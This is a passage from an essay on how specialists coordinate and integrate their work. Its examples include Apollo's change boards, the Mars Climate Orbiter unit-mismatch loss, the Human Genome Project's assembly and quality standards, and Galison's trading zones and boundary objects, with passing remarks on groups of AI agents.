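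The same condition applies to groups of AI agents. In Tomašev and colleagues' example of the financial report, agent A divides the work roughly as people have long done, so it could follow a familiar pattern without discovering anything about the problem. For a task that nobody has divided before, the group would need something like the clicks of the faulty safe, or a member able to work out which parts will affect which.

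## How systems engineering makes separately built parts fit

Groups that divide up a project must later fit their work together. Chrysler and its windscreen-wiper supplier eventually managed this by telephone, but a spacecraft may have thousands of suppliers, and nobody can adjust a badly fitting part after launch. Systems engineering is the discipline that specifies, checks and controls how separately built parts work together. It relies heavily on documents, tests and committees, so it is a useful case for examining how much integration procedures can achieve by themselves.

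### From a mission goal to a unit of measurement

NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* describes design as a process that repeats at each level. A team decides what the whole system must do and allocates requirements to its main parts. The designers of each part then take these as their top-level requirements and divide them again.

The Mars Climate Orbiter, launched in December 1998, shows how a mission's goal leads to detailed requirements for its parts. It was meant to orbit Mars as a weather satellite and relay signals from a lander. It therefore had to arrive at the right height, and navigators on Earth had to know its path accurately. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels. Pressure from sunlight gradually sped them up, so thrusters had to fire to slow them down, and each firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path. A program on the ground had to report these nudges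 to the navigators in a file.

At this level, the goal of studying Martian weather has led to a requirement about a file. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes the specification for the file's format and units. The specification required thruster impulse (force multiplied by time) to be in newton-seconds.

Engineers call a document that defines a connection in this way an interface control document. The International Council on Systems Engineering, INCOSE (2016), says the definition must cover the characteristics of each side where they meet, what crosses between them, and the medium it crosses through. For two bolted structures, these might be the materials, the loads and the bolts. For the orbiter, the two sides were programs, and numbers crossed between them in a file.

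In the handbook's section on interfaces, NASA also tells engineers to use this document to set test objectives and plans. Engineers could have tested the orbiter's file end to end by running data for a thruster firing of known strength through both programs and checking the resulting change in velocity.

Suppose the contractor had wanted to switch the file to pound-seconds. Under the handbook's procedure, it would have submitted a change request. An interface working group, with technical members from both sides, would have helped assess the effects, either independently or as part of a larger change control board. If an interface needs approval from all sides, every side must agree before the new version replaces the old one in the project's records. This process would have given the navigators a chance to object or to change their own program.

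### Why interfaces dominate

A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 parts have 4,950. Suppose designers group the parts into ten modules of ten, and parts in different modules interact only through the connection between their modules. There are then 450 pairs inside the modules (45 in each) and 45 pairs of modules, for a total of 495. These totals are upper limits, since many pairs in a real machine may never interact.

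Apollo's engineers aimed for this kind of near-decomposability. George Low writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that the design rule was to minimize the functional interfaces between complex pieces of hardware. Only about 100 wires connected the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft, most of them for detecting emergencies. The electrical power for an action always came from the side that performed it. For example, a relay closing in the rocket could fire the spacecraft's escape motor, but the current came from the spacecraft's batteries.

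Low thought one person could fully understand this interface and deal with the effects of a change on either side. He guessed that ten times as many wires would have required a hundred or perhaps a thousand times as many people. Counting combinations of wires gives similar figures. Going from 100 wires to 1,000 multiplies the number of pairs by about 100, from 4,950 to 499,500, and the number of groups of three by about 1,000.

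Some parts affect each other outside the planned connections. Rocket engines shake the whole vehicle, breaking structural joints and electrical connections far from the engines. In *The Secret of Apollo*, the historian Stephen Johnson describes vibration as one of the first "system issues", because structural, propulsion and electrical engineers could not solve it separately.

### From ballistic missiles to Apollo

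Johnson traces much of the discipline to the US Air Force's ballistic missile program. The aircraft company Convair had been working on the design of the Atlas missile since 1946, but Bernard Schriever, the general who took charge of the program in 1954, doubted that the company could manage the whole missile. So he gave the systems engineering to a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge. The Air Force later barred the firm from producing hardware for any missile program where it had this role, so its work was to make other companies' products fit together.

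Working with outside scientists, the integrator Ramo-Wooldridge found early on that a blunt nose cone could weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. A lighter nose cone needed a smaller rocket, so the missile's required weight fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and the number of engines from five to three. Finding this reduction required people who could trace how a change in one component affected the rest of the design.

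But the program kept poor records. To save time, Schriever overlapped research, design, testing and production, a method he called concurrency. Ramo-Wooldridge's staff could issue binding directives to contractors but often preferred to persuade them in meetings, so many design changes left no contractual record. Procurement officers later found many mismatches between the official record and what the contractors were doing. Atlas also failed often in tests in 1956 and 1957. Much of the technology was new, so poor records can't explain all the failures, but the program responded with more formal testing and tighter control of changes.

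NASA borrowed these methods for Apollo. According to Edwards AFB News, George Mueller, who ran NASA's manned spaceflight office, wanted to recruit Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had kept the Minuteman missile on schedule and within its predicted cost. In May 1964, Phillips issued a manual on configuration management, which means keeping an approved description of the system and controlling every change to it. Each NASA centre had to set up a change board.

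*Moonport*, Apollo Explorer's history of the launch site, explains how the boards handled interfaces. Panels of engineers from different centres first reached technical agreement on a requirement. At the Kennedy Space Center, a change board then circulated a "request for impact" to find out whether the proposal would harm any of the centre's work, what it would cost and when the operations staff needed it. A separate NASA procedure required each centre's board to record its decision in a numbered directive and put the number on the interface document, so readers could see which boards had acted on it.

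The paperwork could become an obstacle. By 1968, the Apollo program had a worrying backlog of unapproved interface documents. Boeing investigated and found that Kennedy Space Center's documents contained irrelevant material and that the processing was too complicated. The centre spent about six months simplifying its procedures and cleared the documents before the first crewed flight that October.

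Low's own board controlled significant changes to the spacecraft. It met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969 and approved 1,341 of the 1,697 changes it considered. Low attributes the high approval rate to earlier screening, which let through only changes considered essential to flight safety. The board gave a small piece of plastic for an astronaut's pen the same technical scrutiny as the new hatch it examined after the fatal Apollo 1 fire. Low later found few decisions he would change, but as program manager he had made the final decisions himself.

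Europe's attempt to build a rocket in the same years went much worse. Different countries developed the three stages of Europa I, and when the Germans and Italians first tried to join their sections, the connecting rings had different diameters. Johnson reports that every flight with more than one stage failed, and that interface problems caused all but one of the failures. The project had an integration group, but member states restricted the data it needed, and the project's central office could not award contracts or direct the engineering. Apollo had far more money, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of management, but it suggests that an integration group can achieve little if the builders can withhold information from it.

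### How the Mars Climate Orbiter failed

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated Mars Climate Orbiter, while Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver had built it and operated it in flight. The interface specification between them correctly required impulses in newton-seconds, but the ground program gave them in pound-seconds. Since one pound of force is 4.45 newtons, a firing of 10 pound-seconds delivers 44.5 newton-seconds. The navigation software would treat the 10 as newton-seconds and underestimate the push by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft's onboard software used the right units.

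Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The orbiter's solar array was asymmetrical, so sunlight twisted the spacecraft and built up spin in the flywheels. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over every day to cancel the effect, but they later decided this was unnecessary, and nobody told the operations navigators.

Format errors made the files unusable for the first four months, so the navigators estimated the effects of the thruster firings themselves, using emailed notices of when they occurred. Usable files arrived in April 1999, and within a week the navigators noticed that the figures understated the effect of the firings. They could not measure the full error directly. They tracked the spacecraft by its Doppler shift, the change in radio frequency caused by motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters mostly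 pushed it sideways.

The project had a formal procedure for reporting and tracking anomalies, but the team relied on email, and some members did not know what the procedure was for. The operations navigators had joined shortly before launch and had missed the design reviews and the testing of the ground software. The office running the flight was handling three missions and had no systems engineers. NASA's investigators also found a widespread belief that orbiting Mars was routine.

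In early September, the navigators planned a course correction that should have produced a first pass 226 km above Mars. During the following week, their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival, to as low as 110 km. The orbiter could survive a pass as low as 80 km. The team discussed another correction but had not prepared for one, and the arrival sequence already running on board left no time for it. On 23 September, the signal disappeared 49 seconds early and never returned. Calculations with the corrected data put the orbiter's lowest point at 57 km.

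Four days later, the navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers, and the unit error was discovered within another two days. The loss had given them a much stronger reason to look, but the information had been available for months.

Apollo's managers also investigated less serious problems. On Apollo 10, a fuel-cell temperature began to oscillate, which set off an alarm but caused no other trouble. Low explains that until engineers understood the cause, they could not be sure that the oscillations would always stay small. After analysing and testing a fuel cell, NASA and two contractors worked out how to stop the oscillations. The program resolved every anomaly from a crewed flight before the next launch, often with only about six weeks to do it.

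### Whether documents can do the integrating

The orbiter's loss can support the view that documents and reviews integrate the parts. The specification gave the right unit, and checking it required no insight about Mars. In the news report *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, JPL's Tom Gavin blames the system of checks and balances for not catching such a simple error. A bounded tool could have done this check. The spacecraft was sending its own velocity calculations to Earth, so a program that compared them with the ground figures should have found the same ratio, about 4.45, after each firing.

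Someone would still have had to know that the comparison was worth making, and the navigators did not learn until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending these calculations. Similarly, a database could have automatically alerted the navigators that the daily turn had been cancelled, but only if someone had already recorded that their work depended on how often the thrusters fired.

For this reason, others argue that the documents work only when people can judge across disciplines. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the related argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a good system needs conceptual integrity, a consistent set of design ideas. He thought these ideas must come from one mind or a few minds in close agreement, though many other people can then build the parts. Conceptual integrity requires more than fit, since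 parts can satisfy every interface document and still make an incoherent product.

The orbiter's investigators recommended an audit of all the data passing between the two teams. They also recommended that the companion lander, still on its way to Mars, have a mission systems engineer to act as a bridge between the spacecraft, its instruments and operations on the ground. Neither recommendation requires one person to know every part in detail, so systems engineering supports the weaker claim.

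Systems engineering supports the stronger claim only for dependencies that somebody has already identified. For those, much of the routine work is comparing values, sending notices and recording approvals, which simple software can do. An automatic alarm could also have opened an anomaly report in April 1999. But finding the cause required connecting a navigation error to a program in another organization. People in the flight office were capable of making that connection and still missed it, so general intelligence without a working procedure was not enough either.

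Change boards divide some of the judgment among specialists. Low's board heard from specialists in hardware, flight operations, safety, medicine and science, none of whom had to master the others' subjects. The program manager made the final decision, so he had to understand their arguments well enough to weigh them. Requiring unanimous approval avoids giving one person that job. Each group can report how a change would affect its own part, but if the change makes one part slightly worse and the whole system much better, someone still has to recognize the benefit and persuade the group whose part gets worse.

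## Genome projects and standardized work

Apollo's change boards judged proposals one at a time, because a hatch and a fuel cell raise different questions. Sequencing a genome means repeating similar work millions of times, so a project can settle many questions once, in a shared standard, and then combine results from laboratories that know little about one another. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, used this approach across laboratories in six countries to determine the order of most of the roughly three billion bases, the chemical letters A, C, G and T, in a human genome.

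### Mapped clones and random fragments

A sequencing machine of the time could read only about 500 bases at a time. The project's laboratories therefore began with longer pieces of DNA, typically 100,000 to 200,000 bases, and inserted each one into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Biologists call the copied piece a clone. The laboratories cut the clones with an enzyme and compared the lengths of the fragments to find which clones overlapped, then arranged them in a map. Each sequencing centre was responsible for particular chromosomes or regions and sequenced the clones that covered them.

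The centre broke many copies of each clone at random points and sequenced the fragments. A program then joined overlapping reads into contigs, which are continuous stretches of sequence. Because the breaks are random, the reads miss some bases. If the reads cover each base c times on average, the expected share missed is e^(−c). In a clone of 150,000 bases, fourfold coverage misses 1.8%, or about 2,700 bases, while eightfold coverage misses about 50.

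More reads alone could not complete a clone, because human DNA is full of repeats. If the same sequence occurs twice in a clone, the program may merge the two copies and fail to place the sequence between them. One sign of this is an unusually high number of reads. If the rest of the clone has eight per base, the merged copies have about 16. Specialists called finishers looked for such signs, ordered further laboratory work and closed the gaps. The clones served as modules, since a mistake of this kind usually affected only one clone and its centre could correct it without involving anyone else.

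### A score for every base

A laboratory that uses someone else's sequence needs to know how far to trust it. Phred, a program from Phil Green's group at the University of Washington, gave the project a common measure. The machines' raw output was a row of coloured peaks, one for each base. From the shape and spacing of the peaks, Phred estimated the probability P that it had named a base wrongly. Its developers had calibrated these estimates on DNA whose sequence they already knew. The Phred score is

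Q = −10 log₁₀(P)

For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, P is 10⁻⁴, its logarithm is −4, and Q is 40. A score of 30 means 1 error in 1,000. The project adopted 1 in 10,000 as the highest acceptable error rate for finished sequence, which would still allow 300,000 errors in three billion bases.

The logarithm makes evidence easy to combine. Suppose two reads name the same base and each has a score of 20, a 1 in 100 chance of error. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, so the pair scores 40. A program can add the scores without knowing who did the sequencing. Hardwig's scientists had to judge their colleagues when they could not check the evidence, and a calibrated program takes over part of that judgment. But if two reads share a flaw, perhaps because the same chemistry fails on the same run of bases, adding their scores overstates the certainty of the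 result. A high score for every base also does not guarantee that a program has joined the contigs in the right order.

### Releasing the data every day

Common scores would have been less useful if each centre had kept its data until publication. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded much of the work, invited about 50 scientists and administrators to a meeting in Bermuda. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, they agreed to put raw data on the internet immediately, give nobody privileged early access, and not seek patents. Under these Bermuda principles, centres were to make daily releases of assembled sequences longer than 1,000 bases, whereas an American policy of 1992 had allowed six months.

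*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of sequence data to biologists who studied a nematode worm. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the sequencing of the worm's genome, had found that early sharing helped laboratories check quality and coordinate their work. They then defended the practice for the human genome, where it also addressed worries that gene patents would hold back research.

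Some scientists feared that premature release would spread poor data, and data-access policies in Germany, Japan and France conflicted with the principles. Maxson Jones and colleagues show that agreement depended partly on the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Other countries had to accommodate the principles to stay in the project, although they obtained exceptions. The integrators of the Europa I rocket had no comparable power over member states that withheld data.

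### From a hundred laboratories to a few large centres

The sequencing of yeast, whose genome is about 250 times smaller than the human one, had already shown that many small groups could produce a single sequence. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the Belgian biologist André Goffeau organized a group of European laboratories in 1989 to sequence the yeast genome. The effort grew to more than 600 scientists in about 100 laboratories. Their 1996 report, *Life with 6000 genes*, presented a sequence of 12,068,000 bases with 5,885 potential protein-coding genes. In *Yeast Sequencing*, García-Sancho, Lowe and colleagues contrast this European network with the large-centre model that the United States was developing, chiefly as a pilot for the human genome. Two American centres sequenced about a fifth of the yeast genome.

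The network needed active management. Sternberg, in *BioWorld Today*, quotes Goffeau on a "gentleman's agreement" of 1993 not to compete or stake out territory. The project several times moved DNA fragments from one team to another according to their abilities. A standard format lets a coordinator combine the teams' results, but the coordinator needs a different kind of skill to judge that a team is struggling and persuade it to give up its fragments.

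A few large centres ended up doing most of the sequencing for the human genome, and cost is one likely reason. *Uncorking wine yeast genomics from grape to glass* puts the yeast project at about eight years and $30–40 million, or roughly $3 per base. At that price, three billion bases would have cost close to $9 billion, about three times the Human Genome Project's planned budget. Large centres could keep expensive robots in steady use and train their staff in one procedure. But the yeast sequence fits together too, so concentrating the work seems to have served more to gain speed and save money than to make integration possible.

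Nobody could read through three billion bases, but many participants understood how the whole procedure worked. The sequencing therefore supports the weaker claim only in a limited sense, as does the *Palau*'s routine fix.

### The assembly of June 2000

Under the original plan, centres would finish each clone and the map would show how the finished clones fitted together, so no program was needed to assemble the whole genome from fragments. Then, in 1998, a new company that became Celera Genomics announced that it would sequence the human genome sooner, and the public project decided to produce a rough draft of the whole genome before finishing it. The draft clones were in pieces, often in unknown order. Kent and Haussler (2001), in *Assembly of the Working Draft of the Human Genome with GigAssembler*, report roughly 400,000 of these pieces, called contigs, in about 30,000 clones, or about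 13 per clone. The change of plan had created a large integration job, and it was not clear who should do it.

Eric Lander, who directed one of the large centres, had asked David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to help analyse the genome. Then the project's leader, Francis Collins, told the consortium that it would present its draft at the White House in about a month. Kulp reports in *The Human Genome Project’s legacy is still yielding new advances* that Haussler remembered the news as "like a thunderbolt", because the draft was closer to a pile of fragments than a genome.

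Jim Kent, a graduate student in biology at Santa Cruz, began writing GigAssembler, a genome assembly program, in May 2000, according to the local news site Lookout. UC Santa Cruz (2001) describes him working 80-hour weeks in the office behind his house and icing his wrists when they hurt. He wrote most of the program in about four weeks. It was 10,000 lines of code according to Lookout and 20,000 according to Kulp's article. Haussler's team ran it on a hastily built cluster of 100 computers and finished just in time for the White House announcement in June.

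GigAssembler first merged contigs that overlapped. It then had to put the merged pieces in order and work out which way round each one went, using several kinds of evidence:

- Cells copy genes into messenger RNA. If the beginning of an RNA molecule matches piece A and its end matches piece B, A comes before B, and the direction of each match shows which way the piece should face.
- Laboratories had sequenced both ends of many DNA fragments of roughly known length. If one end lies in piece B and the other in piece C, then B and C are neighbours, and the fragment's length limits the gap between them.

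These clues sometimes conflict because a repeated sequence can match in several places. GigAssembler added links one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and rejected any that contradicted the order it had already built. The resulting draft had about 2.7 billion bases and covered an estimated 88% of the genome.

### How much depended on Jim Kent

Without Kent, the consortium would probably have gone to the White House with no assembled genome. Haussler's team also included two other graduate students and a systems engineer, but Kent wrote most of the code, and nobody else in the consortium had a finished program ready. Much of the story comes from his own university and his supervisor, who had reason to celebrate him. However, the short time between the first line of code and the announcement supports their account.

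It is much less likely that the human genome would have remained unassembled without Kent. Celera's programmers wrote their own assembler, although the assembly they published also drew on the public data. The UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute records that by June 2001 several research groups were meeting to compare their work on assembly, which was still unfinished and harder than expected. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information later took over producing the public assembly. Kent's work appears to have determined when a usable draft arrived, and perhaps how good the first one was. A single case cannot show how often science depends on such people. Studies of what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies offer a better test.

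The project's standards also helped Kent to contribute. He did not work at a sequencing centre, but he could start immediately because the data were public and in a common form. A project with private data would have needed someone equally able on its own staff. Open standards make a project less dependent on any particular person because more people can attempt a missing job, but someone still has to notice the job and be able to do it. Kent had been a professional programmer before he studied biology, so he understood both what the evidence meant and how to make a computer use it.

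Writing the program in 2000 required general intelligence, but following its rules for merging and ordering contigs did not. The *Palau*'s crew had faced a similar gap between finding a procedure and following it.

### What software does now, and what experts still do

The reference genome of 2003 still lacked about 8% of human DNA, much of it long repeats that could not be assembled from short reads. Using newer machines that can read tens of thousands of bases at a time, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the first gap-free human genome in 2022. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium has been assembling genomes from many people, because any single reference lacks variants that other people carry. It released 47 genomes in 2023 and more than 200 in May 2025, and *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* gives its goal as 350 people by mid-2026. *HPRC2*, a July 2026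 preprint by Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, describes the consortium's second release, which has 230.

Software now does most of the routine work, beginning with the choice of whom to sequence. An algorithm ranked candidates by repeatedly picking the person who would add the largest number of common variants still missing from the collection. Other programs joined the reads, corrected individual bases and searched for errors. Automated assembly produced 3,666 chromosomes, 35% of the total, from end to end without gaps. Two partner institutions, in Tokyo and Milan, sequenced 14 of the people separately. To combine their data with its own, the consortium harmonized sequencing depth, the conversion of raw signals into bases and quality checks.

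This process still fails in some regions, including the short arms of five chromosomes and a repetitive stretch of the Y chromosome. *Time‐Efficient and Informatic‐Skill‐Light Gap‐Filling for Telomere‐to‐Telomere Genome Assembly* reports that automatic assembly typically takes a few days, but filling the remaining gaps by hand may take weeks or months and requires extensive experience.

In *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) describe how experts worked to perfect one man's genome, known as HG002. They started from an automated assembly and closed gaps by borrowing from other assemblies or by studying the program's graph of possible joins and choosing a path. Then they made about 38,000 corrections over three rounds. In the first two rounds, software proposed large sets of corrections and volunteers checked random examples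 from each. If the volunteers judged more than half of the examples correct, the team applied the entire set. Some of those changes could be wrong, but a set that is mostly right should leave fewer errors than before, and nobody has to check thousands of changes individually.

The team also had to decide when to distrust its own checks. One program compares short strings of bases in an assembly with strings in reads from the man and his parents. It flagged large blocks of antibody genes as mix-ups between the maternal and paternal chromosomes, but the assembly was correct. The sequenced DNA came from blood cells that had rearranged their antibody genes, as such cells normally do, so the parents' strings were unreliable for checking those regions. The researchers confirmed this with other cells from the same man and checked the regions by hand. A program could now include a rule for antibody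 genes, but someone first had to connect the warning to the way immune cells rearrange their DNA.

Phred's scale is still in use, though programs now estimate the scores of whole assemblies by different methods. Between the first and last versions of HG002, the estimated score rose from 63.1 to 68.9, or from about one error in two million bases to one in eight million. Some corrections barely changed the score because the method cannot detect certain errors inside repeats. Lucas and colleagues tested a similar estimate by building an ordinary assembly of HG002 and comparing it with the near-perfect one. The estimate was 54.2 and the direct comparison gave 51, which means the assembly had about twice as many errors as estimated. They consider this a good match, but they could measure the difference only because people had already done the slow work on HG002. Developers have also used HG002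 to build automated assembly methods, so expert curation of a few genomes helps software assemble many others.

The share of sequence counted as unreliable depends on the method. *Evaluating genome assemblies with HMM-Flagger* found that it fell from 0.94% to 0.38% on average between the two pangenome releases. Lucas and colleagues report higher figures, 6.9% falling to 3.1%, because they divided the genome into windows of at least 500,000 bases and counted a whole window as unreliable if it contained a gap or a flagged error. Their measure suits researchers who need long unbroken regions. Both measures show a similar improvement, but a project that mixed figures from the two would get meaningless results.

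### When the data are standard and the meaning is not

An accurate sequence doesn't show what the DNA does. In 2001 the Human Genome Project estimated that people have 30,000 to 40,000 protein-coding genes. Hansen and colleagues list 19,956 on the chromosomes that HG002 inherited from his mother and 19,190 on those from his father. Their software found most of these genes by matching them to an earlier genome. It also copied the labels that distinguish coding genes from non-coding genes and pseudogenes (degenerate gene copies that biologists assume have no function). Copying keeps the two annotations consistent but would also carry over any mistaken label.

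The largest dispute over interpretation concerned ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, a consortium that set out to catalogue the working parts of the human genome. Its laboratories used common protocols so that they could pool results from well over a hundred cell types. In 2012 the consortium announced that it could assign biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if a reproducible biochemical event occurred there in at least one cell type, such as a protein binding to the DNA or the cell copying it into RNA. The regions where it found DNA-binding proteins covered only about 8% of the genome, so the 80% figure depended on counting much broader kinds of activity.

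In *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013), the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues attacked the claim that 80% of the human genome is functional. They argued that a function is an effect that natural selection has preserved. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. Similarly, a cell may copy DNA into RNA without gaining anything from it. Their evidence was that selection appears to preserve less than 10% of the genome. If 80% were functional, most functional DNA could mutate without harm, which they considered absurd.

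Comparisons between species can miss DNA that became useful only recently, so the share of the genome that selection has preserved may underestimate the share that is functional. This supports ENCODE's side, although the gap between 10% and 80% is large. In 2014 several members of the consortium accepted that biochemical, genetic and evolutionary evidence lead to different answers and that none is sufficient alone. The argument was mainly about which measurements should count, so better protocols could not have prevented it. A biochemist could call a stretch of DNA functional because it shows biochemical activity, and an evolutionary biologist could look at the same result and disagree.

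## How specialties learn to talk to each other

The dispute over the ENCODE genome project was partly about what "functional" means, yet both sides could use the same sequence data. Specialists often work together for years without agreeing on what a shared term means. They may rely on a simplified common language, on objects that each group uses in its own way, or on people who can follow another field's conversation without being able to do its work.

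### A common language for random numbers

The historian Peter Galison had worked out the idea of a trading zone by 1989 and developed it at length in *Image and Logic* (1997). A trading zone is a setting in which specialties with different theories and vocabularies coordinate on a local task. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison compares it to swapping a salt shaker for a statuette. One party may treat the statuette as a religious object and the other as a decoration, but they only have to agree on the swap. Traders without a common language often develop a pidgin, a simplified language for doing business, and a pidgin can grow into a creole, a full language that people grow up speaking. Galison thinks scientists develop shared languages in a similar way, and he calls them interlanguages.

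One of Galison's main cases began at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where physicists wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb design would work. They could not solve the equations, and no laboratory experiment could reach a hundred million degrees. *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* (Galison, 1996) describes how John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis turned to simulation with random numbers, which Metropolis named the Monte Carlo method.

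To follow a neutron through a block of metal, for example, a program must decide how far it travels before it hits a nucleus. In von Neumann's scheme, the chance of covering a distance d without a collision is 10^(−fd), where f depends on the material. The program draws a random number λ between 0 and 1, sets it equal to that chance, and solves for the distance:

d = −log₁₀(λ) / f

If f is 0.1 per centimetre, a draw of 0.5 sends the neutron about 3 cm and a draw of 0.1 sends it 10 cm. The program uses further draws to determine whether the nucleus deflects the neutron, absorbs it, or splits and releases more neutrons. After simulating many neutrons this way, it can estimate what the whole block will do.

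Physicists, mathematicians, statisticians and electrical engineers worked together at Los Alamos in 1948 and 1949 to simulate the bomb. The physicists knew the properties of the materials, the mathematicians could devise the random numbers, and the statisticians knew how far to trust a sample. The electrical engineers were just as necessary, because by von Neumann's figures one person calculating by hand would have needed about 211 years for a single simulation. A wider community joined these groups at conferences between 1949 and 1954.

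Specialists disagreed about what the method was. Statisticians saw a familiar sampling technique and were slow to join in. Numerical analysts saw another way to solve equations. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought it imitated nature directly, and used the example of dye spreading along a thin tube. If each dye molecule moves one step left or right depending on a coin toss, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start after 100 tosses is 10 steps. The standard diffusion equation gives the same spread. King regarded the equation as an approximation to a random process, while a traditional mathematical physicist regarded the coin tosses as an approximation to the equation, but they could still compare their answers.

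Even "random" took on a more modest meaning. Von Neumann's method was to square an eight-digit number, keep the middle eight digits and repeat. With four digits, 1234 squared is 01522756, which gives 5227 and then 3215. In January 1948, Alston Householder of Oak Ridge, another nuclear laboratory, asked whether this really produced an endless random sequence, and said work there would stop until he had an answer. Von Neumann replied that any such sequence must eventually repeat. He only wanted between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers that looked random enough to pass some simple tests, and a physicist could use those numbers without any view on what randomness is.

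The groups also learned common ways to reduce error. If 10 of 1,000 simulated neutrons get through a reactor's concrete shield, the estimate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A simulator can send neutrons towards the shield at ten times their natural rate and count each one that gets through as a tenth of a neutron. This gives more cases to study without inflating the estimate.

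By the 1960s, Monte Carlo simulation had its own journals, experts and theorems, and researchers could make a career in it without belonging to an older discipline. Galison describes this as a pidgin becoming a creole. But decades later, physicists still argued about whether a student who had only simulated experiments should receive a doctorate.

This history supports the weaker claim, because the method worked even though its users did not share an understanding of it. It gives less support to the stronger claim, because although a computer could follow the rules for simulating how neutrons move, people had to work out which parts of each field the others needed. Several of them, especially von Neumann, could move between weapons, weather prediction and fluid dynamics.

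### How far the comparison with trade goes

One objection to Galison's idea is that trade suggests a bargain between equals, while specialties differ in prestige and power. He replies with the example of wartime radar, where theoretical physicists worked with radio engineers, who had much lower standing. The engineers habitually replaced a complicated component with a simpler imaginary circuit that had the same inputs and outputs. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to do this for microwave devices, and Galison argues that the habit shaped his later work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles. Schwinger himself said the radar work had mattered. The case shows that a weaker group can influence a stronger one, though the war gave both groups an unusually strong reason to cooperate.

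A second objection is that "pidgin" is only a metaphor, and a misleading one for a science full of equipment. Galison replies that computer code, algebra and circuit diagrams also have rules for combining their elements, so he counts them as languages. Readers can reject this broad use of "language" and still accept his history, because people with different backgrounds could use the rules for reducing error in a simulation.

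The more serious worry is that every science mixes influences, so the idea of a trading zone might apply too widely to explain anything. Galison restricts it to groups whose practices are stable enough to tell apart. He says it would make no sense to look for a trade between theorists and experimenters in the work of Lord Kelvin, who was both. He also gives examples of exchange languages that died out. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped that "neutronics" would become its own field, but it more or less disappeared. Galison acknowledges that nobody can yet say systematically why some trading zones succeed and others fail. This matters to anyone who hopes to design one for people or AI systems.

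### Objects that several groups can use

Some groups coordinate with much less language in common. In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, covering 1907 to 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted payment for the animals they caught.

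Star and Griesemer called the specimens boundary objects, meaning things that several groups use together but understand differently. Drawings and datasets can also be boundary objects. Grinnell needed trappers to supply skins in good condition, with a record of where and when they had caught each animal, but he didn't need to persuade them of his theory. The museum set standard methods for collecting and labelling. Trappers could follow these with little understanding of zoology, but Grinnell had to know which facts would matter to future research.

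Galison sees boundary objects as a limiting case of a trading zone. In this case, people exchange things but have no rules for combining them into anything new. Nothing new came out of the museum's collection in the way that biochemistry came out of biology and chemistry.

Even a single number can connect two fields. Around 1990, mathematicians were counting the curves of a given type on a certain surface. Physicists working on string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, claimed that their own methods gave the same counts. Neither group could follow the other's reasoning. For curves of degree three, the results were:

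- physicists: 317,206,375
- mathematicians: 2,682,549,425

The two Norwegian mathematicians who had calculated the second figure then found an error in their computer program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number. A very simple machine could have detected the mismatch, but it took specialists in one field to find the error, and years of joint papers, conferences and graduate teaching to explain why the two methods agreed.

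An object can also leave out a crucial detail. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) recall early attempts to copy a type of carbon dioxide laser from circuit diagrams. A builder would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which meant a long wire to the top electrode, and the laser failed. People in touch with a group whose laser worked tended to mount the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, keeping the wire short. Some copied this without knowing why it helped. The diagram showed the connection correctly but not the length of the wire, and the builders did not yet know to ask about it.

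### Fluency without the ability to practise

Builders who had learned from a working laboratory knew things that were hard to get from documents. The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career studying such knowledge. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish the expertise needed to contribute to a field from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to practise the specialty. A manager with interactional expertise in cryogenics could question a cryogenic engineer, understand the answer and notice an evasion, but could not build the cooling system. George Low needed something like this in many fields to chair Apollo's change board.

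In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins explains how such fluency is possible. A community's language depends on the bodies and activities of its members, but an individual can learn it without having the same body or doing the same things. For example, a colour-blind person who grows up hearing constant talk about red and green can learn to talk about them as others do.

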